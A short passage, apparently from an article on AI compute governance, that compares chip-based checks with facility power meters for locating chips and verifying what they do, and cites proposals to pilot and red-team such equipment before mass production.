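The choice also depends on the task. For locating chips, chip-based checks are ahead, because Nvidia is already deploying them and a power meter can't identify the chips drawing the power. Inspectors could also count chips and install security cameras immediately, as Scher and Thiergart propose. For checking what the chips do, a facility meter could probably be in place sooner than a trustworthy activity log. But Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get around both chip-based and off-chip layers until researchers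 have made substantial progress. They recommend running pilot projects first, then having leading security experts try to defeat the equipment, and only then manufacturing it on a large scale.
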